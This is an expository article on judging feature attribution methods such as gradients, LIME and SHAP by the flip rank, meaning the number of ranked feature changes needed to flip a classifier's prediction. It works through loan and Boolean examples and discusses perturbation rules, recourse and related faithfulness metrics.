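# Judging feature attributions by how many feature changes flip a classifier's prediction

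## Classifiers, feature attributions and recourse

A feature attribution scores each input, or feature, of a machine-learning model by how much it mattered to a single prediction. Data scientists use these scores to check models that are too complicated to read directly. Lenders can use them too, because US law requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant the principal reason for the refusal (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, 2018). There are many attribution methods, and they often give different scores for the same prediction. Nobody can look up the correct scores for a real model, so researchers evaluate them by experiment. In one experiment, they change the features in order of score and count how many changes it takes to alter the model's decision.

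### A loan decision as a score and a threshold

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". It usually computes a numerical score from the input's features and then compares the score with a threshold. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) writes the score as $f(x)$ and the threshold as $t$. The classifier predicts one class if $f(x) > t$ and the other class if not.

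Suppose a lender looks at three features. Home ownership is Boolean, meaning that it takes only two values: 1 for owners and 0 for everyone else. Income and debt are numerical, and the lender counts both in thousands of dollars. It approves a loan when

$$f(x) = 1.5 \times \text{home} + 0.05 \times \text{income} - 0.10 \times \text{debt} - 2.5$$

is above zero. (These are made-up numbers, to keep the arithmetic easy.) An applicant who rents, earns $30,000 and owes $8,000 scores −1.8, so the lender refuses. Owning a home would lift the score to −0.3, which is a big jump and still a refusal. Another $7,000 of income on top of that would bring it to 0.05, and the decision would flip. The score responds to every change, but the predicted class changes only at the threshold.

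This lender's formula is easy to read, but real lenders often use models that are much harder to read, such as the large collections of decision trees that Albini and colleagues study. Feature attributions are used to explain the predictions of such models.

### Three ways of scoring the features

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) defines a local feature attribution as a vector $e = (e_1, \dots, e_D)$ in which $e_j$ is the estimated importance of feature $x_j$ for the prediction on one input $x$. A global explanation would instead describe the model's logic for all inputs. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) gives an example for a refused application: age 0.8, income 0.0, education −0.2. The sign shows whether a feature pushed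 towards the refusal or against it, and the size shows how strongly. Here age contributed most to the refusal, income contributed nothing, and education counted slightly in the applicant's favour. Sorting the features by the size of their scores gives a ranking.

The plain gradient is the simplest way to get such scores. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) compute the slope of a class's predicted probability with respect to each feature at a given input. A positive slope means that a small increase in the feature would raise the probability, and a steeper slope means a stronger effect. For classifiers that output a class but no probability, Baehrens and colleagues fit a smooth approximation and use its gradient instead.

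LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, scores features by running the model, without using its gradients. It makes many randomly altered copies of the input and records the model's output on each. Each copy gets a weight of $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original input and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME then fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, with a cap on the number of features, and uses the coefficients as the scores. The linear model only has to fit near the original input, but Ribeiro and colleagues concede that it can fail even there if the original model is sufficiently non-linear.

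SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) comes from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. Start with none of the applicant's features known, reveal them one at a time, and note how far each one moves the expected output. The amount can depend on the order, so the SHAP value is the average over all orders. Albini and colleagues write it, for a set $\mathcal{F}$ of $m$ features, as

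$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{S \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \binom{m-1}{|S|}^{-1} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

Here $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ keep the applicant's values and the rest take their values from a background dataset, often the training data. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so practical versions of SHAP either sample subsets or use the model's structure.

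### Why the rankings differ

For a linear model, one can calculate all this by hand. The gradient of the score with respect to a feature is that feature's weight, $w_j$. Turning the score into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve multiplies every weight by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. If the features are independent of one another, the SHAP value is $w_j(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$, where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's average in the background data. Lundberg and Lee also derive this.

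Now suppose that 60% of the lender's applicants own a home, and that they earn $50,000 and owe $10,000 on average. Among approved applicants the figures are 90%, $55,000 and $5,000. The refused renter's scores come out like this, with negative SHAP values pushing towards refusal:

| Feature | Applicant's value | Gradient | SHAP against all applicants | SHAP against approved applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
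| Owns a home | 0 | 1.50 | −0.90 | −1.35 |
| Income (thousands) | 30 | 0.05 | −1.00 | −1.25 |
| Debt (thousands) | 8 | −0.10 | +0.20 | −0.30 |

The gradient ranks home ownership first, then debt, then income. SHAP with all applicants as the baseline ranks income first and debt last. With only approved applicants as the baseline, SHAP ranks home ownership first and income a close second.

The gradient ranking depends on the units. If money is measured in hundreds of thousands of dollars, the weights become 5 for income and −10 for debt, and home ownership drops to last place, although no loan decision changes. SHAP values don't depend on the units, but they do depend on the background. The renter's debt of $8,000 counts in their favour when the background is all applicants, because it is lower than usual for that group, but counts against them when the background is approved applicants, who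 usually owe less. Albini and colleagues make the same point about real lending. A customer with a new account and no mortgage gets a different explanation when compared with customers in a similar position than when compared with the average customer, who may well own a home.

LIME returns roughly the weights if it fits the raw feature values, and something like a SHAP column if it fits a yes-or-no code for whether each feature keeps its value or takes a reference value. Lundberg and Lee prove that LIME's regression yields Shapley values under one particular weighting of the altered copies, and point out that it does not under LIME's usual settings.

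None of these columns is mistaken. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they trace many disagreements to choices such as the reference value, how the input is altered, and what it means for a feature to be absent. They think it usually makes little sense to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because the methods define importance differently.

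The disagreement is common in practice. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient-based methods on several datasets. One dataset described 1,000 German loan applicants by twenty features each, and another described criminal defendants by seven. The methods disagreed more on the loan data. But even on the defendant data, when the classifier was a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked higher by one method tended to be ranked lower by the other.

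Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. One described two explanations that ranked salary and credit score in opposite orders. Twenty-four thought that scores from different methods were not comparable, so they looked instead at the top features, their order and their signs. A test that uses only the order of the features at least avoids comparing numbers on different scales.

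### Faithfulness and plausibility

How good a ranking is depends on its purpose, and one purpose is to find out what the model is doing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can easily be plausible but unfaithful. For example, a loan officer will accept a list with income at the top and may doubt one with the applicant's web browser at the top, even if the model relies on the browser.

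Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that convince and mislead, for example when a judge takes a neat account of a reoffending forecast for the model's real reasoning. They argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. An explanation can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them off bad answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its output.

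*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether the explanation helps someone reach a goal) as separate dimensions of quality. For text, *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists different measures for plausibility and faithfulness. Plausibility is measured by how much the words an explanation picks out overlap with those human annotators marked, and faithfulness by how much the model's confidence falls when the words the explanation picked out are removed.

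### Counterfactuals and recourse

A refused applicant, by contrast, wants to get the loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose explaining decisions with counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an input that receive a different prediction. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have accepted them at £45,000. They prefer counterfactuals that change the input as little as possible, but add that several varied ones may help more than the closest one alone. The renter in the table has at least two: earning $67,000 with everything else the same, or owning a home and earning $37,000.

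Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a better decision by changing features they can change (such as income, but not age). Ustun and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. For a person with features $x$, the solution is the action $a$ with the lowest $\text{cost}(a; x)$ such that the model approves $x + a$, where $a$ must come from the set $A(x)$ of changes open to that person. If no action in the set works, that person has no recourse under the model.

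They argue that attributions provide no useful information about recourse, partly because the scores do not identify a change that would get the person the decision they want. The table supports this view, since one column ranks income first but $67,000 appears nowhere in the table.

### The missing answer key

Making a proposed change in the data and running the model again easily shows whether the change flips the model's decision. Faithfulness is much harder to check because, as Sun points out, nobody can directly observe a model's decision process. Researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions.

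Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features responsible for the true outcome, such as whatever makes borrowers default, from the features that influence the model's prediction. A faithful explanation has to reflect the second kind, even where the model has picked up an accidental correlation from its training data. The influence of each feature is normally unknown for real models, so they build artificial datasets in which they know the importance of each component by design. This lets them check explanations against correct answers, but only for artificial problems. Elsewhere, researchers have improvised. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics, and several studies that found many widely used ones unreliable.

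The made-up lender's entire formula is visible, yet three different rankings are defensible. This suggests that the problem can remain even when we know exactly how a classifier works.

Most researchers test feature attributions by changing the input and watching the output. The assumption, according to *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), is that altering important parts of the input should change the prediction significantly, while altering irrelevant parts should change it very little. Jacovi and Goldberg describe the version for text, in which the tester erases the words the explanation ranks highest and expects the decision to change. A loan application has no obvious equivalent of erasing a word, so the tester has to replace the applicant's income with some other value. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that such replacements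 can introduce artefacts or produce inputs unlike the model's training data.

The flip test applies this idea to the predicted class. It changes the features one at a time in the order of the attribution, leaving earlier changes in place, until the prediction flips. The flip rank is the number of features changed by then, and lower counts as better. One can read a low flip rank as a sign that the explanation is faithful, because it puts the features the model relies on first. It can also be a sign that the explanation is useful advice, because it points a refused loan applicant to a few changes that would get the loan.

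## How the rank at which a prediction flips is computed

The flip test needs a classifier, an input, an attribution for that input, and a perturbation rule. The perturbation rule fixes what a feature's value becomes when the test changes it, for example zero, or the average over all applicants. The tester then does the following:

1. Run the classifier on the original input and note the predicted class.
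2. Sort the features from most to least important according to the attribution.
3. Change the top feature and run the classifier again.
4. If the class is still the same, change the next feature as well, leaving the earlier changes in place, and run the classifier again. Repeat until the class changes or the features run out.
5. At the first flip, stop and count the changed features.

Write $c(x)$ for the predicted class of an input $x$, and $x^{(k)}$ for the same input with its top $k$ features changed. Then the flip rank is

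$$T(x) = \min\{\,k : c(x^{(k)}) \neq c(x)\,\}$$

With more than two classes, a move to any other class counts as a flip. The test uses only the predicted class, so it works even on a model that returns no probabilities. Finding a flip at rank 7 takes eight runs of the model, including the one on the original input. Changing half the features at once and then narrowing down can take fewer runs, but it can miss the first flip because a prediction can flip back when more features change.

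### A worked example

Take a classifier with five Boolean features that accepts an input if this score is positive:

$$3x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_4 - x_5 - 3.5$$

The input (1, 1, 1, 1, 0) scores 4.5, so the classifier accepts it. Let the perturbation rule be negation, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Negating feature 1 lowers the score by 3. Features 2 and 3 lower it by 2 each, and features 4 and 5 by 1 each. (Feature 5 starts at 0 and has a negative weight, so switching it on counts against acceptance.)

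Suppose an attribution ranks the features in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Negating feature 1 lowers the score to 1.5, and the classifier still accepts the input. Negating feature 2 as well lowers the score to −0.5, and the classifier rejects the input, so the flip rank is 2. If another attribution ranks the features in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, 5, the score falls to 3.5, then 1.5, then −0.5, so the flip rank is 3. The first attribution does better on this test because its flip rank is lower.

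The order of the features after the flip doesn't affect the result. The order 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 also gets a flip rank of 2, even though it puts the feature with the largest weight second and feature 3 last.

### Signs and ties

Attribution scores can be positive or negative, so "most important first" is ambiguous. A tester can sort by signed score, which puts features that count towards the prediction first and those that count against it last, or by absolute value, which puts features with large scores first regardless of sign.

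*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes signed sorting as the convention for text. Its example is a film review that calls the plot "a bit boring" but that a classifier still rates positive. The word "boring" counts against the positive rating, so it gets a negative score and ranks below words with no effect. This order suits the flip test because deleting "boring" would only make the review look more positive.

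In the lender example from the previous section, the choice of ordering determines whether the prediction flips. The refused renter scores −1.8. Suppose the perturbation rule replaces each value with the average over all applicants: 0.6 for home ownership, $50,000 for income and $10,000 for debt. No applicant has an ownership value of 0.6, but the formula can still use it. Sorting the gradient by absolute size gives the order home, debt, income. The score rises to −0.9, falls to −1.1 because the average applicant owes more than the renter, then rises to −0.1. The lender refuses at every step, so the prediction never flips. Sorting the same gradient by sign gives the order home, income, debt. The score then reaches 0.1 at the second change, so the flip rank is 2. Changing the debt as well would lower the score to −0.1, and the lender would refuse again.

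Signed sorting works here partly because all three averages happen to be higher than the renter's values, and a gradient's sign gives the effect of increasing a feature. If the renter owed $15,000, lowering the debt to the average would help, but the signed gradient would still put debt last. SHAP values avoid this problem if their background matches the replacement values, because for a linear model with independent features, their signs show the effect of moving between the background value and the renter's value.

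Ties matter less, but they can distort a result. LIME produces them whenever it caps the number of features and leaves the rest at zero. Many sorting routines keep tied features in the order of the dataset's columns. In the five-feature example, an attribution that scored every feature zero would then rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and get a flip rank of 2, the same as a ranking by weight. With the columns reversed, the same attribution would get 4. A tester can avoid this by ordering tied features randomly several times and averaging the flip ranks.

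### Cumulative changes or one feature at a time

The flip test leaves each change in place, while some related tests undo each change before making the next. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes one of these related tests for a toolkit of explanation methods. The tester replaces the top feature with a base value, records the model's probability for the original class, restores the feature, and repeats this for the next one. The tester then correlates the importance scores with these probabilities to see whether replacing features with higher scores causes bigger drops.

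One could also record the rank of the first feature whose change flips the prediction on its own. But in the five-feature example, the largest single effect is 3 and the score starts at 4.5, so no single change flips the prediction and this version of the test gives no result for any ranking. The drops in score (3, 2, 2, 1 and 1) are still informative.

Deleting one token (a word or piece of a word) usually does not change a real text classifier's prediction. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) deleted only the top-ranked token from each text. When tokens were ranked by plain attention scores, this flipped 5.4% or 8.4% of predictions on average, depending on the type of attention. A modified ranking flipped 14.0%.

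Cumulative changes also have a drawback, because the changed set can include features that did not help flip the prediction. For example, the order 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 flips the prediction at rank 3, but negating features 1 and 2 would have been enough. The flip rank still counts feature 5. That is reasonable for grading a ranking, since feature 5 should not have come first, but the changed features are not necessarily a minimal explanation of the decision.

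### Inputs that never flip

If the tester changes all the features, every ranking ends with the same fully changed input. If the classifier gives that input a different class, every ranking must flip the prediction at some point. Some rankings can flip the prediction while others don't only if the fully changed input keeps the original class. This was the renter's case, because the lender also refuses an applicant with average values for every feature.

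A prediction can also fail to flip because the tester stops changing features early or because the attribution lists only a few features. In all these cases $T(x)$ is undefined, and the tester has to decide how to handle such inputs before averaging.

Leaving out inputs whose predictions don't flip is a bad choice. Suppose a tester tries two attribution methods on the same ten applicants, each with twenty features, and stops after changing ten features per applicant. For six applicants, the prediction flips at rank 2 under both methods. For the other four, it flips at rank 9 under method A and doesn't flip under method B.

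| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, leaving out inputs that did not flip | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Mean, counting them as rank 11 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Median, counting them as rank 11 | 2 | 2 |
| Share flipped by rank 5 | 60% | 60% |
| Share flipped by rank 10 | 100% | 60% |

Method B does no better than method A on any applicant and does worse on four. But B's mean looks far better than A's when the tester leaves out the failures, because the applicants who are hard to flip are then left out of B's average but not A's. Averaging over only the six applicants who flip under both methods gives each method a mean of 2.0, which removes the bias but hides B's failures.

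Counting a failure as rank 11 puts the methods in the right order, although 11 is only the lowest rank at which those applicants could have flipped. The median does not depend on the exact rank assigned to failures, but here it does not show the difference between the methods at all. The share of applicants flipped by each rank can be computed without assigning failures a rank, and a curve of these shares over all ranks shows both the early flips and the failures. A study that reports only a mean should at least state how many inputs never flipped and how it counted them.

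### Ranks and fractions

Texts differ in length, so researchers often divide the flip rank by the number of tokens. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, define this fraction as the smallest $k/l_x$ at which deleting the top $k$ tokens changes the predicted class, where $l_x$ is the number of tokens in the text. They give texts that never flip a score of 1. This keeps every text in the average, but it doesn't distinguish these texts from those that flip only when the last token is deleted.

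Dividing the rank by the text's length can make a big difference. The texts that Chrysostomou and Aletras used ranged from film-review sentences averaging 20 words to medical records averaging 2,180. A rank of 5 is a quarter of the average sentence's length and about 0.2% of the average record's.

Dividing each rank by the number of features in the input can change which method wins. Suppose method A flips a 10-token text at rank 5 and a 100-token text at rank 10, while method B flips them at ranks 2 and 20. Method A has the lower mean rank (7.5 against 11), but method B has the lower mean fraction (0.20 against 0.30). The mean rank depends mostly on long texts, while the fraction treats a tenth of a short text like a tenth of a long one. The order of the methods doesn't change for a loan dataset in which every applicant has the same features, because the fraction is then the rank divided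 by a constant.

### From switching points to decision flips

Research on text has used this measure under several names. In 2018, Nguyen called it the switching point, the point in the ranking at which deleting words switches the prediction to another class. In 2019, Serrano and Smith applied the idea to attention weights, which determine how much each token contributes when a neural network combines the tokens of a text. Researchers had often read these weights as explanations. Serrano and Smith erased the weights from the top of a ranking downwards and recorded the fraction erased when the decision flipped.

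Chrysostomou and Aletras used the same fraction but deleted the tokens from the text instead of removing their attention weights. The two interventions differ because the network's internal representation of a token also carries information about the words around it, so a word can still affect the prediction through its neighbours after its own attention weight is removed. Their two "decision flip" measures are the average fraction of tokens deleted before the prediction flips and the percentage of predictions that flip when only the top token is deleted, which is the share flipped by rank 1.

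Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data*, used the same procedure, but to find counterfactuals. They reasoned that a good enough importance ranking should lead to one quickly. In their example, a model predicts a person's gender from the films they have watched. The algorithm removes films from the person's list, starting from the top of a LIME or SHAP ranking, until the predicted gender changes. The removed films are the explanation, and the number of films removed is the flip rank.

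Ramon and colleagues allow features to change only from 1 to 0, so a film that a person has watched can be changed to unwatched, but not the reverse. This makes sense when each person has watched only a few of thousands of films. However, if the classifier relies on what someone has *not* watched, its prediction may never flip. In the five-feature example, feature 5 couldn't be changed, because it starts at 0.

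Two papers address recourse in ways that can look similar to computing a flip rank, but neither changes the top features cumulatively and counts them. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), which studies explanations for people who want a different decision, sorts the features by absolute score and drops those at zero. It then reports, for each rank $k$, the share of people who could get the decision they want by changing the $k$-th feature alone. On an input like the one in the worked example, where no single feature is enough, every rank would count as a failure. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) uses "recourse" to mean deciding whether to raise or lower one feature, such as a credit score, to improve the model's output.

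### Flip probability for language models

A language model can act as a classifier by answering with a label such as "Positive" or "Negative". In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) test attributions for two such models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, on film reviews and yes-or-no questions. They delete tokens in 20 steps of 5%, starting with the top-ranked ones, and at each step record the flip probability, which is how often the answer changes. They also run the test in reverse, starting without the tokens and inserting the most important ones first. Each test is scored by the area under its flip-probability curve, where a larger area is better for deletion and a smaller one is better for insertion.

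The area under the deletion curve is closely related to the flip rank. If a text's prediction flips after a fraction $\tau$ of its tokens is deleted and never flips back, the text contributes $1 - \tau$ to the area. The area is then one minus the average $\tau$, with $\tau = 1$ for a text whose prediction never flips. Huang and Chan's deletion areas run from about 0.17 to 0.36. If few predictions flipped back, well over half of a typical text had to be deleted before its prediction flipped.

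The curve is coarser than the exact rank, because one step on a 200-token review deletes ten tokens. It also includes answers that flip back, whereas the flip rank stops at the first flip. Unlike an ordinary classifier, a language model can answer with something other than one of the labels. Huang and Chan end Llama's input with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because the model might otherwise not answer in the right format.

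### Flips and changes in probability

Many other tests change the input in the same order but record how much the model's probability for the original class falls. A common one is comprehensiveness, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020. Chan and colleagues write it as

$$\text{COMP} = \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{q \in B} \left[ p(x) - p(x \setminus x_{:q\%}) \right], \qquad B = \{1, 5, 10, 20, 50\}$$

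where $p$ is the probability of the originally predicted class and $x \setminus x_{:q\%}$ is the text without its top $q$% of tokens. The bigger the average drop, the better the explanation. Sufficiency keeps only the top tokens and deletes the rest, so a smaller drop is better. Both need five altered copies of a text whatever its length, while the flip rank may need one for every token. Pixel-flipping, as *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) describes it, changes everything except the top $M$ features and averages the model's output for the class over every $M$ from zero to all of them.

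These measures respond to changes before and after the flip, which can reverse a comparison. The table shows four orders from the five-feature example. The last column averages the score over the whole run, including the starting score of 4.5, so a lower average means the score fell faster.

| Order | Score after each change | Flip rank | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.5, −0.5, −2.5, −3.5, −4.5 | 2 | −0.83 |
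| 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 | 2.5, −0.5, −1.5, −2.5, −4.5 | 2 | −0.33 |
| 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 | 2.5, 0.5, −2.5, −3.5, −4.5 | 3 | −0.50 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1, 5 | 3.5, 1.5, −0.5, −3.5, −4.5 | 3 | 0.17 |

The order 2, 1, 5, 4, 3 has a better flip rank than 2, 3, 1, 4, 5 because it reaches the threshold sooner. Its average score is worse because it then changes two weak features, 5 and 4, before feature 3.

Chan and colleagues found an even sharper conflict in a real case, where a neural network rated the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Of four attribution methods, LIME ranked first by the fraction of tokens needed for a flip and last by sufficiency. These ranks were reversed for a method that scores each word by the effect of leaving it out.

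The flip rank also depends on how far the input starts from the threshold. If the constant in the five-feature score changes from −3.5 to −7.5, the input scores 0.5 instead of 4.5. Any single change then flips the prediction, so every order gets a flip rank of 1, even though the weights are the same. A low average flip rank may therefore mean only that the model was unsure about many of the inputs. Comparing attribution methods on the same model and inputs avoids part of this problem, but inputs that flip after one change under any order still can't be used to tell which method is better.

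*Same Facts, Different Updates* (2026), a study of language models that does not concern feature attributions, shows the effect of the threshold on real data. It measures how personal attributes shift a model's choice between two people in a medical allocation problem. The largest shift in probability for any model and attribute compared was DeepSeek V4 Flash's response to a person being a caregiver, but this flipped its choice in only 19% of cases, compared with 81% for GPT-5-mini. DeepSeek had often started further from the 50% threshold, so even a large shift did not always cross it. *Same Facts, Different Updates* uses the average shift as its main measure because it is more stable in small samples, but describes flip rates as easier to interpret for deployment.

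Probability measures can disagree with one another, which weakens the case for them. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure called infidelity can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. Infidelity uses the attribution scores to predict how much the model's output will change under a set of perturbations, and averages the squared errors. Doubling every attribution score would change the infidelity but not the flip rank, which is a drawback of the flip rank when the sizes of the scores are meant to be informative.

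Probability measures can also favour attribution methods that work almost like the test itself. Huang and Chan cite Value Zeroing, which scores a token by setting its internal representation to zero and measuring the effect on the model. They expect it to be the theoretical upper bound when the test measures changes in probability. They think this advantage may weaken when the test counts flips, because a large drop in probability then matters only if it changes the label.

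## Rules for changing Boolean and numerical features

The flip rank depends on both the ranking and the perturbation rule. *Helper Functions*, a catalogue from the German AI research centre DFKI, lists the common options: zeros, averages, random noise, values drawn from other records, and values copied from the nearest neighbour or from an example of the opposite class. According to the catalogue, the choice can significantly affect a test's results and their interpretation.

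### Negation and deletion

A Boolean feature can change to only one other value, so the tester mainly has to decide whether to change zeros. Negation turns zeros into ones, while deletion leaves them unchanged.

Negation makes sense when a 0 is as informative as a 1. Boumazouza, Cheikh-Alili and colleagues (2021), in *ASTERYX*, use a logic solver to look for counterfactuals and let both 0s and 1s change. In their example, a model predicts the party of a member of the US Congress from sixteen votes, where 1 is a vote in favour and 0 a vote against. They approximate the model near one member with three small decision trees that decide by majority, and all three predict "Democrat". One tree can predict "Republican" only for members who voted for aid to El Salvador, and another only for members who voted to freeze physicians' fees. This member voted against both. Negating those two votes flips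 the prediction, so a ranking that puts them first gets a flip rank of 2. Deletion can never flip the prediction, because it cannot turn a vote against into a vote in favour, so those two trees keep predicting "Democrat" and outvote the third.

Text and behavioural data are different because almost every value is 0. In the 13 datasets that Ramon and colleagues used, between 93.7% and 99.99% of the values were zeros. Their Facebook dataset has 122,924 features, and the average person whose prediction they explained had a 1 for about 83 of them. Negation would let the tester switch on any of the other 122,841. Most of these zeros carry little information, because someone who has not liked a page may never have seen it. Adding words to an email produces a different email and does not test which words mattered in the original.

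Deletion also suits the attribution methods people use on such data. Ramon and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP with zero as the reference value, so only nonzero features got a score. LIME's software had no version for behavioural data, so they rewrote each person's record as an artificial text with a word for each nonzero feature.

The number of 1s in an instance limits how high the flip rank can go. In Ramon and colleagues' Flickr dataset, the average was two or three, so even a bad ranking gets a low flip rank. One of their film datasets had averages above 150, so rankings can differ far more in flip rank.

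### Categories that take up several columns

Many models cannot take a word such as "nurse" as input. A common solution, called one-hot encoding, gives each occupation its own 0/1 column and puts a 1 in exactly one of them. If the person is a nurse, negating the "nurse" column leaves them with no occupation, while negating the "teacher" column gives them two.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that LIME creates such people itself if it receives the columns separately. In the census data Patel used, 12 features become 106 columns, and occupation alone would get 15 attribution scores. Averaging is also unsafe if occupation is stored as a single numerical code. If nurses have code 3 and teachers code 4, their average is 3.5, which matches no occupation, so the encoder puts a 0 in every column.

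The solution is to treat a categorical feature's columns as one feature. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022), a study of tabular data by researchers at the US bank Capital One, adds up the columns' scores to rank the feature. It then replaces the feature's category with the most common one, one drawn from the training data, or one picked at random from the remaining categories. Changing a person's job from nurse to teacher now counts as one change, although it alters two columns. The study's German credit dataset has 20 features but 61 columns, so a flip rank of 5 is not equally good when counted in features or in columns.

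For SHAP, adding up the scores of a feature's columns only approximates the feature's own score. For example, a model might approve only nurses who own a home, by checking that "nurse" is 1, "teacher" is 0 and "home" is 1. If the input is a nurse who owns a home and the baseline is a teacher who rents, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when all three columns have the nurse's values. Each column therefore gets a SHAP value of 1/3, and the two occupation columns add up to 2/3. If those two columns are grouped into one feature beforehand, occupation and home ownership are equally necessary, so they tie at 1/2 each instead of occupation ranking first.

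*On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the Shapley values of a group's columns "a common misconception". *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (2021) notes that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. The two are equal when the model adds up the effects of its columns, as a linear model does. For decision trees, *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) shows how to compute the grouped value by treating the columns as one "super-feature" and always replacing them together.

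Numerical features can cause the same problem. Some datasets store income as yes-or-no columns, such as "at least $3,000 a month", "at least $5,000" and "at least $10,000". Negating only the middle one can describe someone who earns at least $10,000 but less than $5,000, so these columns also have to change together.

Grouping makes the new occupation valid, but it may not fit the rest of the record. The new category is still drawn independently of the other features, so a 19-year-old student could become a judge. Patel therefore calls grouping a mitigation and not a solution.

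### Replacing a number with zero, the mean or the median

Zero is the simplest replacement, but its meaning depends on the feature. The renter in the earlier lender example earns $30,000, owes $8,000 and scores −1.8. Setting their income to zero lowers the score by 1.5, while setting their debt to zero raises it by 0.8. The meaning of zero also depends on how the data are stored. Standardising a feature, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, makes zero its average value. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) point out in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* that setting pixels to zero may have no effect on an image with a black background, because the background pixels are already zero.

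The mean and median do not depend on where a scale puts its zero. They differ when a few values are extreme. If nine applicants earn $40,000 and one earns $140,000, the mean is $50,000 and the median is $40,000. Hameed and colleagues chose the median because they considered it more meaningful than zero for tabular data. For a Boolean feature such as home ownership, the median is the more common value, whereas the mean may be 0.6. A linear model gives 0.6 most of the effect of owning a home, while a decision tree that splits at 0.5 treats it the same as owning one.

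In sparse data, replacing a feature with its median is almost the same as deleting it, because nearly every feature is 0 for more than half the people. In a table where most applicants own a home, median replacement turns renters into owners and leaves owners unchanged. With any fixed replacement value, a feature that already has that value cannot contribute to a flip. For example, replacing income with the average cannot help flip the prediction for an applicant who already has an average income, however heavily the model relies on income.

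Replacing a numerical feature with its mean moves high values down and low values up, so the tester doesn't have to choose a direction. This helps when the feature's effect is not monotonic, meaning that the score does not always rise or always fall as the feature increases. Suppose a classifier labels patients as ill if their temperature is too high or too low. Replacing the temperature with the mean removes the reason for the label in both cases. But it has little effect on patients labelled healthy, whose temperature is probably near the mean already.

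### Shifting a number

A shift moves a feature by a set amount from its current value. The amount can be a fraction of the value, such as 10%, or one standard deviation of that feature in the data.

Changing a numerical feature by a fixed fraction of its value makes sense for quantities with a natural zero, such as income. It makes less sense for temperature, because 10% of 20°C is 2 degrees, while 10% of the same temperature in kelvin is about 29. A value of zero doesn't change. In standardised data, reducing every value by 10% raises the negative ones, which are about half of the total.

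Changing a feature by one standard deviation avoids the dependence on units and on the position of zero, but it assumes that a typical difference between people is a comparable change for every feature. If a feature is skewed, the change can also produce an impossible value. For example, if the standard deviation of debt is $10,000, lowering the renter's $8,000 debt by that amount gives −$2,000. The tester can stop at zero, but then the debt changes by less than one standard deviation.

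Both kinds of shift need a direction. The sign of an attribution score does not reliably show this direction. For example, the renter's debt had a positive SHAP value against all applicants, although more debt lowers the model's score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* generalises the problem to methods that are complete (their scores add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear (the scores for a sum of models are the sums of the scores for each model). If the model is flexible enough, a user cannot determine from these scores whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output.

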